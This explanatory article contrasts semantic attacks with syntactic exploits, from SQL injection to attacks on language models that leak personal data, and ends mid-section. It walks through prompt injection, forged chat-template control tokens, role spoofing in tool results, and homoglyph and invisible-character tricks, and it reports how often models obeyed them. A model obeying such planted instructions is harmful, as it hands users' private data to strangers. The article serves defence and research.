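# Semantic attacks and syntactic exploits on language models, with the disclosure of personal data as the main case

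## Background: form, meaning and personal data in a language model

An attacker can get private information out of a computer system through the form of an input or through its meaning. Suppose a shop keeps its customers' addresses in a database, and the search box on its website builds a database command by copying in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a quotation mark in the right place ends the search term early. The database then treats the rest of the text as part of the command and returns an address the visitor had no right to see. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands.

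The shop also runs a chatbot that can look up orders. A second visitor writes that he is a courier, that rain has ruined the label on a parcel, and that the customer is waiting for the medicine inside. The chatbot replies with the customer's address. The visitor's message contains no odd characters or errors, and he could have worded the same story in many other ways with much the same chance of success.

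The first visitor used a syntactic exploit, an attack that works through the form of the input. Strictly, a syntactic exploit changes how a parser divides a command into its parts. The courier's story was a semantic attack, which works through what the input means to the system that processes it. Both attacks harm the customer in the same way, but the shop's programmers can completely fix the flaw the first visitor exploited, while they have no comparable fix for plausible lies like the courier's.

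### Where the two words come from

The terms "syntactic attack" and "semantic attack" predate today's chatbots. The American defence analyst Martin Libicki used them in *The Mesh and the Net* (National Defense University, 1994), an essay on future warfare. "The Net" was his name for the coming global network of computers and sensors. He sorted attacks on it into three levels. A physical attack damages wires, switches or databases. A syntactic attack disables the network's operating logic and makes it crash. In a semantic attack, someone inserts false statements into the network and its systems treat them as real. Libicki suspected that semantic attacks posed the gravest risk and physical attacks the least, the reverse of how he thought casual observers would rank them.

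The targets in Libicki's examples are machines. In one, a nuclear reactor shuts down when its sensors detect signs of an approaching earthquake, so an attacker feeds it false signs and causes a power crisis. In another, a bank's automated loan officer receives a flood of fabricated applications asking for the money to be paid into one obscure bank, which is a front for arms deals. The program adjusts its rules to win the business. Libicki's *What Is Information Warfare?* adds a useful test. A system under semantic attack keeps working, and its owners believe it is working correctly, but its answers no longer match reality. If they notice, the attack has failed. The shop's chatbot fits this test with one adjustment, because the address it gave was accurate but the reason for giving it was false.

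The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) brought the terms to a wider public that October in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, where he credited Libicki with the scheme. Schneier turned the three levels into three successive waves. Engineers had largely solved the first, physical attacks, because distributed protocols and spare equipment keep a network running when part of it fails. The second wave, syntactic attacks, included software vulnerabilities, flawed cryptography and denial of service, and had occupied computer security for decades. Schneier said that this problem was understood, but he did not claim that anyone knew how to stop the attacks.

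His example of the third wave was two months old. On 25 August 2000, the press release service Internet Wire received a forged email that appeared to come from the company Emulex. It said that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The forger had not broken into any system, but Internet Wire published the announcement without checking its origin or contents, and financial news services passed it on. Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43, temporarily wiping out about $2.54 billion of its market value for a few hours.

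Schneier defined semantic attacks as those that "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". This definition places the weakness in the human reader and is narrower than Libicki's concept. In the same article, however, Schneier thought that false input could do even more damage to computers, because a program receives far less information than a person making the same decision would and cannot ask for corroboration. He wondered about air traffic control and self-steering cars, and noted that investors with pre-programmed sell orders lost the most in the Emulex hoax. Schneier (2003), in *Are you sophisticated enough to recognize an Internet scam?*, focused more on people and described semantic attacks as attacks on the user, not the computer. Later research followed him. Heartfield and Loukas (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and a Survey of Defence Mechanisms*, define a semantic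 attack as manipulation of the interface between user and computer to breach security by deceiving the user, which covers phishing emails and fake virus warnings.

Libicki's original sense of "semantic attack", in which a false statement enters a system and the system acts on it, suits language models best. The later definition does not fit because a language model is not a user. Schneier's picture of the rigid program does not fit either, because a language model accepts any story in any wording and its output changes with the story. For language models, then, the term covers any attack that works through what the input means to the model, whether or not it also deceives a person.

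The two men also disagreed about the remedy. Libicki expected digital signatures and human oversight to catch most false input by the time it mattered. Schneier dismissed signatures as a magic wand. He was right in general, because a signature shows who sent a message but not whether it is true. In the shop's case, though, proof of identity would have stopped the false courier if a program other than the chatbot had required it.

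### What a language model works on

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model assigns a probability P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ) to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. In *SoK*, a study of how attackers construct their inputs, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ inputs of only fifty tokens, which is more than any developer can test.

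The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, until its predictions fit that text. The web contains people's names, telephone numbers and home addresses, so the training text does too unless somebody removes them. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives, and may answer a question with a list of further questions. In a second stage, instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with suitable responses, and usually also on examples of requests that it should refuse. The model generalises from these examples, so it can follow new kinds of instructions and instructions in new layouts. Its usefulness depends on this ability, but the same ability means that it may follow an instruction in an unexpected place.

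The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Everything particular to a conversation reaches the model through the context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can process at once. Several parties write into that window. The operator, the company that builds a service on the model, begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary prose. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that sets the model up as a helpful financial assistant. The user's messages come next. In a system with retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the window. In a system with tools, the model writes a request, such as a query for an order number. Another program carries out the request and puts the result back into the window. An agent is a system that repeats this loop to complete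 a task.

All these contributions reach the model as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, a fixed layout with reserved control tokens, marks where each party's text begins, and developers train their models to give some parties more authority than others. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, the operator's prompt outranks the user's message, while web pages, retrieved documents and tool results have no authority. But a model learns this ranking in training, and nothing outside the model enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, likewise notes that no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data in the context window, and that the model resolves conflicts between them by learned rules of thumb.

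### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection exploits that missing barrier. It is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (documents, web pages, tool results and stored memories). The model is supposed to follow s and u and to treat d only as material. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and places text in u to override s. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in d, and the user may not know it is there.

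*LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, illustrates indirect injection with an email assistant that has to process both the owner's trusted commands and untrusted incoming mail. If the assistant follows an instruction in a stranger's email to forward the owner's contacts, the stranger has carried out an indirect injection. The same email may fail the next time, because the model's output is partly random. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define the attacker's aim as finding the text with the highest probability of producing the response he wants.

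Libicki argued in 1994 that viruses had a limited reach because computers accepted data from anywhere but rarely accepted programs, and data does nothing by itself. He expected networks to weaken this protection by sending code along with data. In a language model the protection is weak even without code, since a sentence in an email can be data for one purpose and a command for another.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its training or its operator's rules forbid. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and specialists draw the line between them in slightly different places. The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which software also joins trusted text to untrusted text. By his definition, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack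 is prompt injection only if the prompt contains both a trusted string and an untrusted one. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying prompt injection when they meant jailbreaking. He also faulted an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition places both under a wider heading, direct prompting attacks.

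Other researchers distinguish jailbreaks from injections by the attacker's aim. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a jailbreaker as someone, typically the user, who wants prohibited content, and an injector as someone who exploits the mixture of trusted and untrusted text to take over the task. This distinction works poorly because an injector may want prohibited content too. Damianakis and Psounis offer a better one. They define a jailbreak by its goal and its target, which is the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding somebody's instructions, so one input can be both. An input that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, since it breaks no rules except the shop's. A request for forbidden content sent to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but it isn't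 an injection because there is no instruction to override. Their definition of a jailbreak is narrower than the one given above, which also covers breaking the operator's rules.

The false courier shows why that wider definition is useful for personal data. His message was a jailbreak because it got the shop's chatbot to give a customer's address to a stranger, which the shop forbids. It is doubtful whether the message was also a prompt injection. If the system prompt allows the chatbot to help couriers with deliveries, he used a false claim to satisfy that rule rather than override it.

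### Personal data, and where a model gets it

European data protection law defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note that the tenant of the top-floor flat is two months behind with the rent is personal data if somebody can work out who lives there, even though it contains no name. Personally identifiable information (PII) is a narrower, mostly American term that in everyday use means items that single a person out, such as a name, an email address or a social security number. A filter that searches a model's output for such items would miss the note about the tenant.

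A language model can produce personal data from three sources, whereas an ordinary database can return an address only if one of its rows contains it. The first source is the model's training data. A model can sometimes reproduce pieces of this text word for word, which researchers call memorisation, so it can disclose personal data that neither the operator nor the user supplied. NIST lists PII in the training data among the things that attackers may try to extract.

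The second place is the context. The model can use anything that the operator, the user, the retrieval software or the tools put there in its next answer, and the courier got his address from there. An attacker does not have to take part in the conversation, because an indirect injection can send a user's information to a third party.

Third, a model can infer personal data. If a user mentions a tram line, a run of night shifts and the noise of a children's ward, a model may be able to name the hospital where she works, even if she hasn't named it and no document records that she works there. The inference may be wrong, but a wrong guess about somebody's employer or illness can also hurt them.

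Who can prevent the disclosure depends on where the data comes from. The shop can deny its chatbot access to the address table, so that the chatbot cannot reveal an address from it in response to the courier's story. But the shop cannot remove an address from the weights of a model that another company trained. If the model inferred the fact, there may be no record to delete.

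## How a syntactic exploit works: SQL injection

The visitor who typed a quotation mark into the shop's search box exploited a mismatch between two programs. The website's program handles a database command as a plain string of characters, while the database processes it as a structured command. Because the website's program never examines that structure, it sends the command on even if the visitor's text has changed the structure.

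### Parsers, grammars and parse trees

Here is a short query in SQL:

`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2`

It requests card numbers from the table of accounts, but only from rows where the user name is John and the card type is 2, which might stand for Visa. Before the database can carry out the query, its parser has to work out how the characters fit together. The parser follows a grammar, a finite list of rules for what each kind of phrase may consist of. A much simplified grammar for the part after WHERE needs four rules:

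```
condition   →  condition OR term    |  term
term        →  term AND comparison  |  comparison
comparison  →  value = value
value       →  name  |  'text'  |  number
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. Under the first rule, a condition is either a term or a shorter condition followed by OR and a term. AND sits one level below OR, so it binds more tightly, as multiplication binds more tightly than addition.

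The parser turns the query into a parse tree, in which each phrase is a node with its parts beneath it and the characters are the leaves. In the tree for John's query, the top node is a condition consisting of one term. That term contains two comparisons joined by AND, `uname='John'` on the left and `cardtype=2` on the right. The right-hand comparison contains a value node, which contains a number node for the single character 2.

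### How one customer's page shows everybody's cards

John's query comes from an example in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006). The paper uses the example to introduce what it describes as the first formal definition of this kind of attack. In the example, an online store lets customers save their card details, and one of its pages lists a customer's card numbers of a chosen type. The page takes the name and card type from the visitor's request and pastes them into the query.

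The programmer made the page double every quotation mark in the input, because SQL treats a doubled mark as an ordinary character that doesn't end the string. This protects the name but not the card type, which is a number. Numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker can add SQL code after the number without typing a quotation mark.

The attacker enters `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, and the condition becomes:

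`uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1`

This condition is grammatical but has a different tree. The top node is now OR. Its left branch holds everything from the first tree, including the 2, and its right branch holds the comparison `1=1`. Because `1=1` is always true, the whole condition is true for every row, and the page displays every card number in the store's database.

Su and Wassermann also mention a real case from 2005. The login page for applicants to a large American university had a similar flaw. An attacker could use it to retrieve personal information about any of hundreds of thousands of people. The university had to warn every applicant in the database about possible identity theft.

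*A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) describes how an attacker can also use UNION, which combines the results of two SQL queries, to make a login form return card numbers from a different table. Even a page that displays no data can leak it. The attacker injects a yes-or-no question about the first character of a stored word, tells the database to wait five seconds if the answer is yes, and times the response. Each answer narrows the range of possible characters. The paper cites a reported rate of about one byte a second.

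Many programmers have tried to stop these attacks by filtering the input, but filters examine the input by itself, and its effect depends on where it is placed in the query. A ban on quotation marks rejects a customer called O'Brian but allows `2 OR 1=1`. A ban on words such as SELECT and FROM blocks ordinary sentences, and an attacker can get around it by writing a banned word as a numeric code that the database decodes and the filter does not. Doubling the quotation marks can fail even for text values. In an example that Halfond and colleagues repeat, a user registers under the name `admin' --`. The website stores the name safely, but later pastes it into a command that changes a password. The quotation mark then ends the name and the two dashes turn the rest of the command into a comment, so the database changes the administrator's password. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*,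 guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, strongly discourages relying on escaping special characters in this way.

### Su and Wassermann's test

Su and Wassermann examine the whole query. They describe a web application as a function P. It takes the inputs i₁ to iₙ, passes each through whatever filter f the programmer has written, and joins the results to fixed strings to make a query q = P(i₁, …, iₙ). The query is an attack if it meets two conditions:

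- q has a valid parse tree.
- For at least one k, the filtered input fₖ(iₖ) appears in q as a substring that is not a valid syntactic form.

A substring is a valid syntactic form if a single node of the tree covers exactly that substring and the programmer permits that kind of node. In the harmless query, one node covers exactly `John` and another covers exactly `2`. In the attacker's query, `2` is in the left branch of the tree and `1=1` is in the right. The only node above both is the condition at the top, which also covers text that the programmer wrote. No node covers exactly `2 OR 1=1`, so the query is an attack.

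The first condition excludes queries that the database would reject anyway. The second accounts for context, since `DROP TABLE employee` deletes a table when it stands alone as a command but is harmless text inside quotation marks. Programmers can adapt the rule by choosing the set of permitted kinds, which Su and Wassermann call U. Most need to permit only simple items such as text and numbers. The bug tracker Bugzilla also lets users save whole search conditions, so its programmers would have to permit conditions too. A condition that is always true does no harm there because it simply filters out no bug reports.

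To apply the definition, a program has to know which characters came from the visitor, and an ordinary query string carries no record of that. Su and Wassermann therefore put a pair of marks around each input before the website's program builds the query. With the marks written as « and », the card type 2 becomes «2», and the marks stay with it as the program copies and joins strings. Su and Wassermann then build an augmented grammar, which has an extra rule for every permitted kind of phrase. The extra rule for numbers is:

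`number*  →  number  |  «number»`

Every other rule that used a number now uses number* instead. Since the marks appear nowhere else in the grammar, a marked query parses only if each marked stretch is one complete phrase of a permitted kind. For example, `cardtype=«2»` parses, but `cardtype=«2 OR 1=1»` fails because no rule allows `OR` after the opening mark and the 2. If a query parses, the checker removes the marks and sends the query to the database. Otherwise, it blocks the query.

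Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure lets a query through if and only if the query is grammatical and is not an attack under their definition. They implemented it in a program called SQLCHECK and tested it on five web applications, including a bookstore and an employee directory, each written in two programming languages. Halfond and Orso supplied the test inputs, compiled from security advisories and similar sources. In each language, SQLCHECK blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests. A check took about 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 80 to 100 milliseconds for a typical round trip over the internet.

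The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it already followed from the proof and nobody had designed the attacks to defeat SQLCHECK. The trial mainly showed that the program carried out the algorithm correctly. SQLCHECK marked the input with two random four-letter strings, and an attacker who found them by exhaustive guessing could have ended the marked section early by including the closing mark in the input. Su and Wassermann describe how to prevent this by neutralizing any copy of the marks that appears in the input. The guarantee also depends on the programmer marking every input and checking every query, which Su and Wassermann did by hand in these applications.

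### Parameterised queries

SQLCHECK allows the website to build a dangerous string and then inspects it. With a parameterised query, the website never builds that string. The programmer writes the complete command in advance, with a question mark wherever a value will go:

`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?`

The website's program sends this text and the visitor's values to the database separately. According to the manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the database first parses the text into a prepared statement and fills in the missing values later. By the time the visitor's input is added, the parse tree is complete and the input can only fill a leaf. If he enters `2 OR 1=1`, the database treats the whole entry as a value for the card type. It may report an error, but it cannot read the OR as an operator. It also treats an apostrophe in text as part of the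 value, so O'Brian can enter his name without trouble. In OWASP's example, a visitor who enters `tom' or '1'='1` starts a search for a user with exactly that name.

This removes the cause of the fault, because the database never interprets the input as part of the command, whatever characters the input contains. Programmers don't have to predict attacks or keep lists of forbidden words.

However, placeholders work only for values. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that some parts of a query cannot be parameters, and OWASP lists table names, column names and sort order as such parts. For these, OWASP recommends using the input only to select from options the programmer has already written. For example, the program can use a yes-or-no value to choose between ascending and descending order, so that none of the visitor's characters enter the command.

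Careless programming can also undo the protection. Halfond and colleagues class prepared statements among the "pseudo-remedies" because they leave code vulnerable unless developers apply them rigorously. They give the example of a database routine that properly accepts its inputs as parameters but then pastes them into a new command string. Prepared statements fully protect each query that uses them throughout, but a large website may contain hundreds of queries, and an attacker needs only one that pastes input into the command.

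Parameterised queries do not check whether the visitor has a right to the data. In Su and Wassermann's example, the page takes the customer's name from the request without confirming that the visitor is that customer. Anyone who enters `John` receives John's card numbers through a normal query with a normal parse tree. OWASP also warns that an attacker can replace one legal value with another that he has no authority to use. This attacker makes a false claim about who he is, as the courier did, and the shop needs a login check to stop him.

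### Ray and Ligatti's objection

Six years after SQLCHECK, Ray and Ligatti argued in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that researchers had been using the wrong criterion. Most of the literature defined an injection attack as one in which the input changes the command's intended syntactic structure. Ray and Ligatti showed that this definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless inputs.

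One attack it misses uses a single ordinary word. Suppose a program builds the condition `password=password`, where the second "password" came from the user. The database reads that word as a column name and compares the column with itself, so the condition is true for every row that has a password. A single node in the parse tree covers the user's word exactly, so SQLCHECK would accept the query if its policy permits names, as the policy in Su and Wassermann's trial did.

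The false alarm arises when a user supplies a file name and a file extension separately, and the program joins them with a dot to search for `filename='f.e'`. One node covers `f.e`, but no node covers `f` or `e` alone. Under Su and Wassermann's definition, this is an attack, although the user supplied only data.

SQLCHECK could handle the first example by forbidding names, but Ray and Ligatti argue that an engineer has no clear way of knowing which kinds of phrase to forbid, and that the same kind may be safe in one position and unsafe in another. For example, the number 40 is data when a query compares something with it, but part of the command when it sets the width of a column in a new table. The false alarm is a harder objection because no choice of permitted kinds removes it, though in practice the programmer can avoid it by joining the two strings first and passing the result as one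 parameter.

Ray and Ligatti's own definition starts from the difference between code and values. A value is an expression with nothing left to compute, such as `2`, `'John'` or `TRUE`. It is closed if it contains no variables that the database still has to look up. Every symbol that is not part of a closed value counts as code. For a command made up of the symbols σ₁ to σₙ, an attack occurs exactly when

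∃i: tainted(σᵢ) ∧ code(σᵢ),

that is, when at least one symbol came from an untrusted source and is code. In `2 OR 1=1`, the three numbers are values, but OR, the equals sign and the spaces are code, so the input is an attack. The word `password` is code because the database has to look up the column. The `f` and the `e` lie inside a closed value and are harmless.

This definition gives the better answer in all these cases, but it is hard to enforce. Ray and Ligatti prove that neither reading a program's source code in advance nor observing only its inputs and outputs can detect every attack without false alarms. A monitor has to follow individual characters through the program while it runs. The final check takes time proportional to the length of the command, but they cite earlier work in which such tracking slowed programs by many thousands of per cent. They also prove, for a simplified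 version of SQL, that if a program always pastes an untrusted input unchanged into its commands, some input will inject code. This result supports the case for parameterised queries.

Son, Shmatikov and McKinley later based a detection tool on this definition in *Diglossia*. Whitelaw (2015), in *Precise Detection of Injection Attacks on Concrete Systems*, uses a stricter version, under which an input is harmless only if it adds or lengthens pieces of data in the command. An input that pulled part of the programmer's command into a quoted string would fail this test, even if all of the attacker's characters ended up as data.

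### What a parser can decide

Ray and Ligatti leave the programmer's intentions out of their definition of code injection because they consider intentions subjective. Under this definition, phpMyAdmin, a tool for sending your own database commands from a browser, performs code injection every time somebody uses it as designed. Ray and Ligatti accept this and compare it to breaking rules for the safe use of computer memory, which a program can do deliberately and harmlessly.

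Buro and Mastroeni, in *Abstract Code Injection*, object that any fixed definition of an attack will misjudge some applications. They imagine a music service that allows each free user one copyrighted song a month and pastes the song's number into a list inside a query. A user who sends a long list of numbers gets songs he hasn't paid for. Another website uses a nearly identical query to let people download documents, and there a long list is normal. The injected text has the same form in both cases, so no rule about form can distinguish the attack from the normal use. Buro and Mastroeni propose that programmers specify which results are safe for each application.

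Their objection means that a syntactic definition can't identify every input that harms the shop, because harm depends on what the shop wanted. But a program can use such a definition to check whether the visitor's text has become part of the command. It needs only the rules of the database language, the finished command and a record of which characters came from outside. Ray and Ligatti note that the rules may have to cover more than grammar. In some languages `1/1/11` could be a date or two divisions, and the parser can't distinguish them without information about the type of value that belongs there. The language and the database determine that type, whatever the visitor intended. A parameterised query can ensure in advance that the visitor's text stays out of the command because databases, unlike language models, keep commands and values separate.

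## Attacks on a language model through the form of its input

Most of a language model's input has no fixed grammar, so an attacker has no quoted string to end early. The exception is the chat template, which has a small, strict syntax. Ordinary software writes it before the model runs, and an attacker who can also write it can carry out an attack very similar to SQL injection.

### From a list of messages to one string

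Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot where her parcel is, and the chatbot looks up the order. The shop's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, explains how software converts such a list into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. It takes four steps:

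1. The template takes the first message and writes an opening mark, the name of the role, the text and a closing mark.
2. It does the same for every other message and joins the results into one string.
3. It adds an opening mark for the assistant, so that the model writes a reply instead of continuing the customer's message.
4. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns the string into a list of numbers, one for each token.

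The marks that separate speakers' turns are control tokens, each with its own reserved number in the vocabulary. In Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, for example, the mark that opens the assistant's turn is number 32001 (Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). The tokenizer looks for these marks first, then splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. In chat training, control tokens appear only at real changes of speaker, so the model learns to treat them as boundaries.

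Templates differ between models, and *Chat Templates*, by Asimov's Addendum, mentions hundreds of public ones. Anyone who can download an open-weight model can also read its template and see which marks it uses.

### Forged control tokens

The fault lies in the fourth step, when the shop's marks and other people's text are already in the same string and the tokenizer converts every mark it finds. An attacker can exploit this in the same way as the quotation mark in the shop's search box. Suppose he places an order and types a closing mark into the field for delivery notes, followed by a complete system message. When the chatbot looks up the order, the tokenizer gives the typed marks the same numbers as the genuine ones. The model then receives a tool result that ends early and a system message that the shop never wrote.

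OpenAI described this risk in 2023 in the documentation for its own template, which survives in a copy posted by edwardzjl (*openai's chat markup language*, 2023). OpenAI called the single-string format unsafe and compared the resulting injections to SQL injection. It also expected clear marks to help "mitigate and eventually solve injections" by showing the model where each instruction came from.

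In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrapped malicious instructions in the target model's own chat template and hid them in tool output. Using the template raised the attack success rate from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents carry out office tasks among planted injections.

Forged marks can also break the software around the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, concerns vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Some control tokens reserve a place for an image. If a user typed one without supplying an image, vLLM looked for image data that did not exist and could crash. Version 0.20.0 fixed the fault.

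### Keeping control tokens out of messages

Developers can remove this fault much as parameterised queries remove SQL injection. They let the template produce control tokens and prevent the text of a message from ever doing so. If C is the set of reserved numbers and E is the function that encodes message text, the condition is

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

The characters of a typed mark can still reach the model as ordinary text. In Willison's example, the mark that is normally token 32001 becomes six ordinary tokens. Willison learned of this remedy from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who also compared the fault to SQL injection. Hugging Face's software has offered the remedy as an option since August 2023. Willison thought the software's standard function for applying templates should handle the problem anyway, but wanted confirmation.

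*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded open-weight chat models. With default settings, all of them converted typed marks into control tokens, and 99.6 per cent also did so through the template function. With the option meant to prevent this switched on, 56.6 per cent still converted at least one mark. The option covers only tokens that a model's publisher has labelled as special, and many publishers do not label the marks around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models use. The gap matters most for agents, because strangers' text usually reaches them through tools.

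Yang and colleagues close the gap by changing the tokenizer. The copy that encodes messages no longer has the table that links the marks to reserved numbers, so no text can produce a control token, however it is spelled. The template inserts the numbers directly. Of the 16,415 altered versions of the marks they tried, 27.3 per cent produced a control token without a defence, 5.1 per cent did with the usual option, and none did with the new tokenizer.

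A cruder defence searches messages for the marks and deletes or replaces them. It also blocked all 16,415 versions, but it damages legitimate text. Yang and colleagues asked five models to copy, count or edit marks in a passage. The models answered 59.9 per cent of these questions correctly with the new tokenizer, 2.2 per cent when a filter had deleted the marks and about 24 per cent when it had replaced them. Few of the shop's customers would notice the damage, but programmers do. In *Disallowed special token found*, on the forum of the software company Sourcegraph, krzysztop asked how to use the company's coding assistant on a project for learning about language models. The assistant rejected his files because they mentioned the marks.

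### Text that only looks like a system message

The new tokenizer guarantees which tokens reach the model, but an attacker can still type text that looks like a system message, and the model may treat it as one.

Zhan and colleagues measured how much of the attack survives. They planted a false system message in a tool result, in one version with real control tokens and in another with the same characters as ordinary tokens. The attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool. These are the success rates in 400 cases where the instruction was to steal the user's data:

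| Model | Real control tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Plain labels instead of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 92.3% | 27.2% | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 76.9% | 39.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 89.5% | 41.6% |

Splitting a mark also lengthens the input, which might by itself have weakened the attack. When Zhan and colleagues added the same number of tokens elsewhere, the success rate changed by less than two percentage points. Splitting the marks therefore cuts the attack's success rate by about half or more on three models, but barely reduces it on Qwen3-8B. That model apparently recognises the imitation by reasoning about the text. In a parallel set of cases with harmful commands, the success rate against the split marks fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning.

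Yang and colleagues at first found a much smaller benefit from removing real control tokens. They gave five models simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and put a forged user turn in the text. The forged turn succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with real control tokens and 92.8 per cent without them. Misspelt marks worked equally well. A false system message became more effective without the real tokens, its success rate rising from 46.9 to 68.0 per cent, because its text then stayed inside the user's own message.

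These models, however, had received no warning about the text, and they followed plain injections, which carry no marks, about 62 per cent of the time. When the system prompt told them to treat the user's message as data, plain injections nearly stopped working on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, but forged turns still succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. Adding the fix to this prompt cut the success rate of forged turns to 50.0 and 23.3 per cent respectively. The fix therefore helps most when the operator has already made plain injections fail, and it helps little on its own.

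Commercial models have the same weakness. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, put imitation marks and a false user request into tool results. They also had the real user make the same request, to separate the effect of impersonation from a model's general willingness to do the task. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks for the real user and 29.7 per cent for the impostor. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8 and 47.8 per cent. The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8 and 22.0 per cent. In a second test with everyday tasks, such as forwarding an email, the impostor succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters, including ones that some real tools would filter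 out.

A model can identify the speaker correctly just by looking back to the last genuine control token. But in ordinary training data, other clues usually give the same answer, since people write short requests and tools return structured data. A model can therefore learn to rely on those clues and make no mistakes until somebody fakes them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) concludes that models follow writing style when it conflicts with the control tokens. Edelman and colleagues found that the results varied by model. Style alone hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake control tokens around neutral text did, whereas GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to style. Training against one trick also gave little protection from the other. After they trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style, it still failed against imitations of its own control tokens.

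One proposed detector uses the source of each token, which is always available to the server. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations as it runs, estimates whether the model is treating a token as tool output. If part of a tool result registers as something else, the server raises an alarm. The probe separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly and adds little computation. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, and the probe cannot detect an injection that does not impersonate another source.

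### Invisible and look-alike characters

Control-token forgery is the attack on a language model that most closely resembles a syntactic exploit in the strict sense. Other form-based attacks depend on particular characters, tokens or spellings but don't break a formal grammar. They tend to fail when the attacker expresses the same meaning in another way.

Some of these attacks exploit the difference between what a person sees and what the computer stores. Unicode, the standard for digital text, gives each character a number called a code point. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in collections of text, describes homoglyphs, characters such as the Latin and Cyrillic a that look the same or nearly so but have different code points. If an attacker replaces a letter in a forbidden word with its homoglyph, a moderator sees the usual word, but a filter that compares code points finds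 no match. The attack works only if the model still recognizes the word. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), popular models recover the original character from many look-alikes but not all, and most failed on one version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

Unicode also contains characters that screens do not display. An attacker can encode a whole instruction in them and paste it into a harmless-looking document. Readers will not see it, but the model receives the characters as tokens. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested two such encodings on five models and collected 8,308 outputs. Models with access to tools followed the hidden instructions orders of magnitude more often, presumably because they could run code to decode them. The most effective encoding depended on which company had made the model. Hints about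 the hidden text also raised compliance, so an invisible message is a weaker threat when the model must decode it without help.

Filters have the same difficulty with altered text. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) lists many other alterations, such as added accents, full-width letters and reversed text, and tests them on six injection and jailbreak detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield.

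The usual defence is to normalise the text before it reaches the filter or the model. Unicode defines four normalisation forms, all of which give a single encoding to characters that should always look identical, such as an é stored as one character and an é stored as a letter plus an accent. Two also merge characters with the same basic meaning, so that a full-width letter becomes an ordinary one. None of the four turns a Cyrillic a into a Latin one, because they are different letters. The operator needs a separate table of look-alikes to do that, and a rule that deletes invisible characters to remove hidden text.

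Normalising can corrupt legitimate input. The broader forms turn a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102. A look-alike table that replaces Cyrillic letters would garble a Russian customer's name, and removing invisible characters would misspell Persian words that use one to separate their parts. The shop can apply strict rules to order numbers, which don't need such characters, and milder rules to names and addresses. It should also normalise before it checks for control tokens, because normalising afterwards could turn full-width imitations into real tokens.

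### When a filter and a model split a word differently

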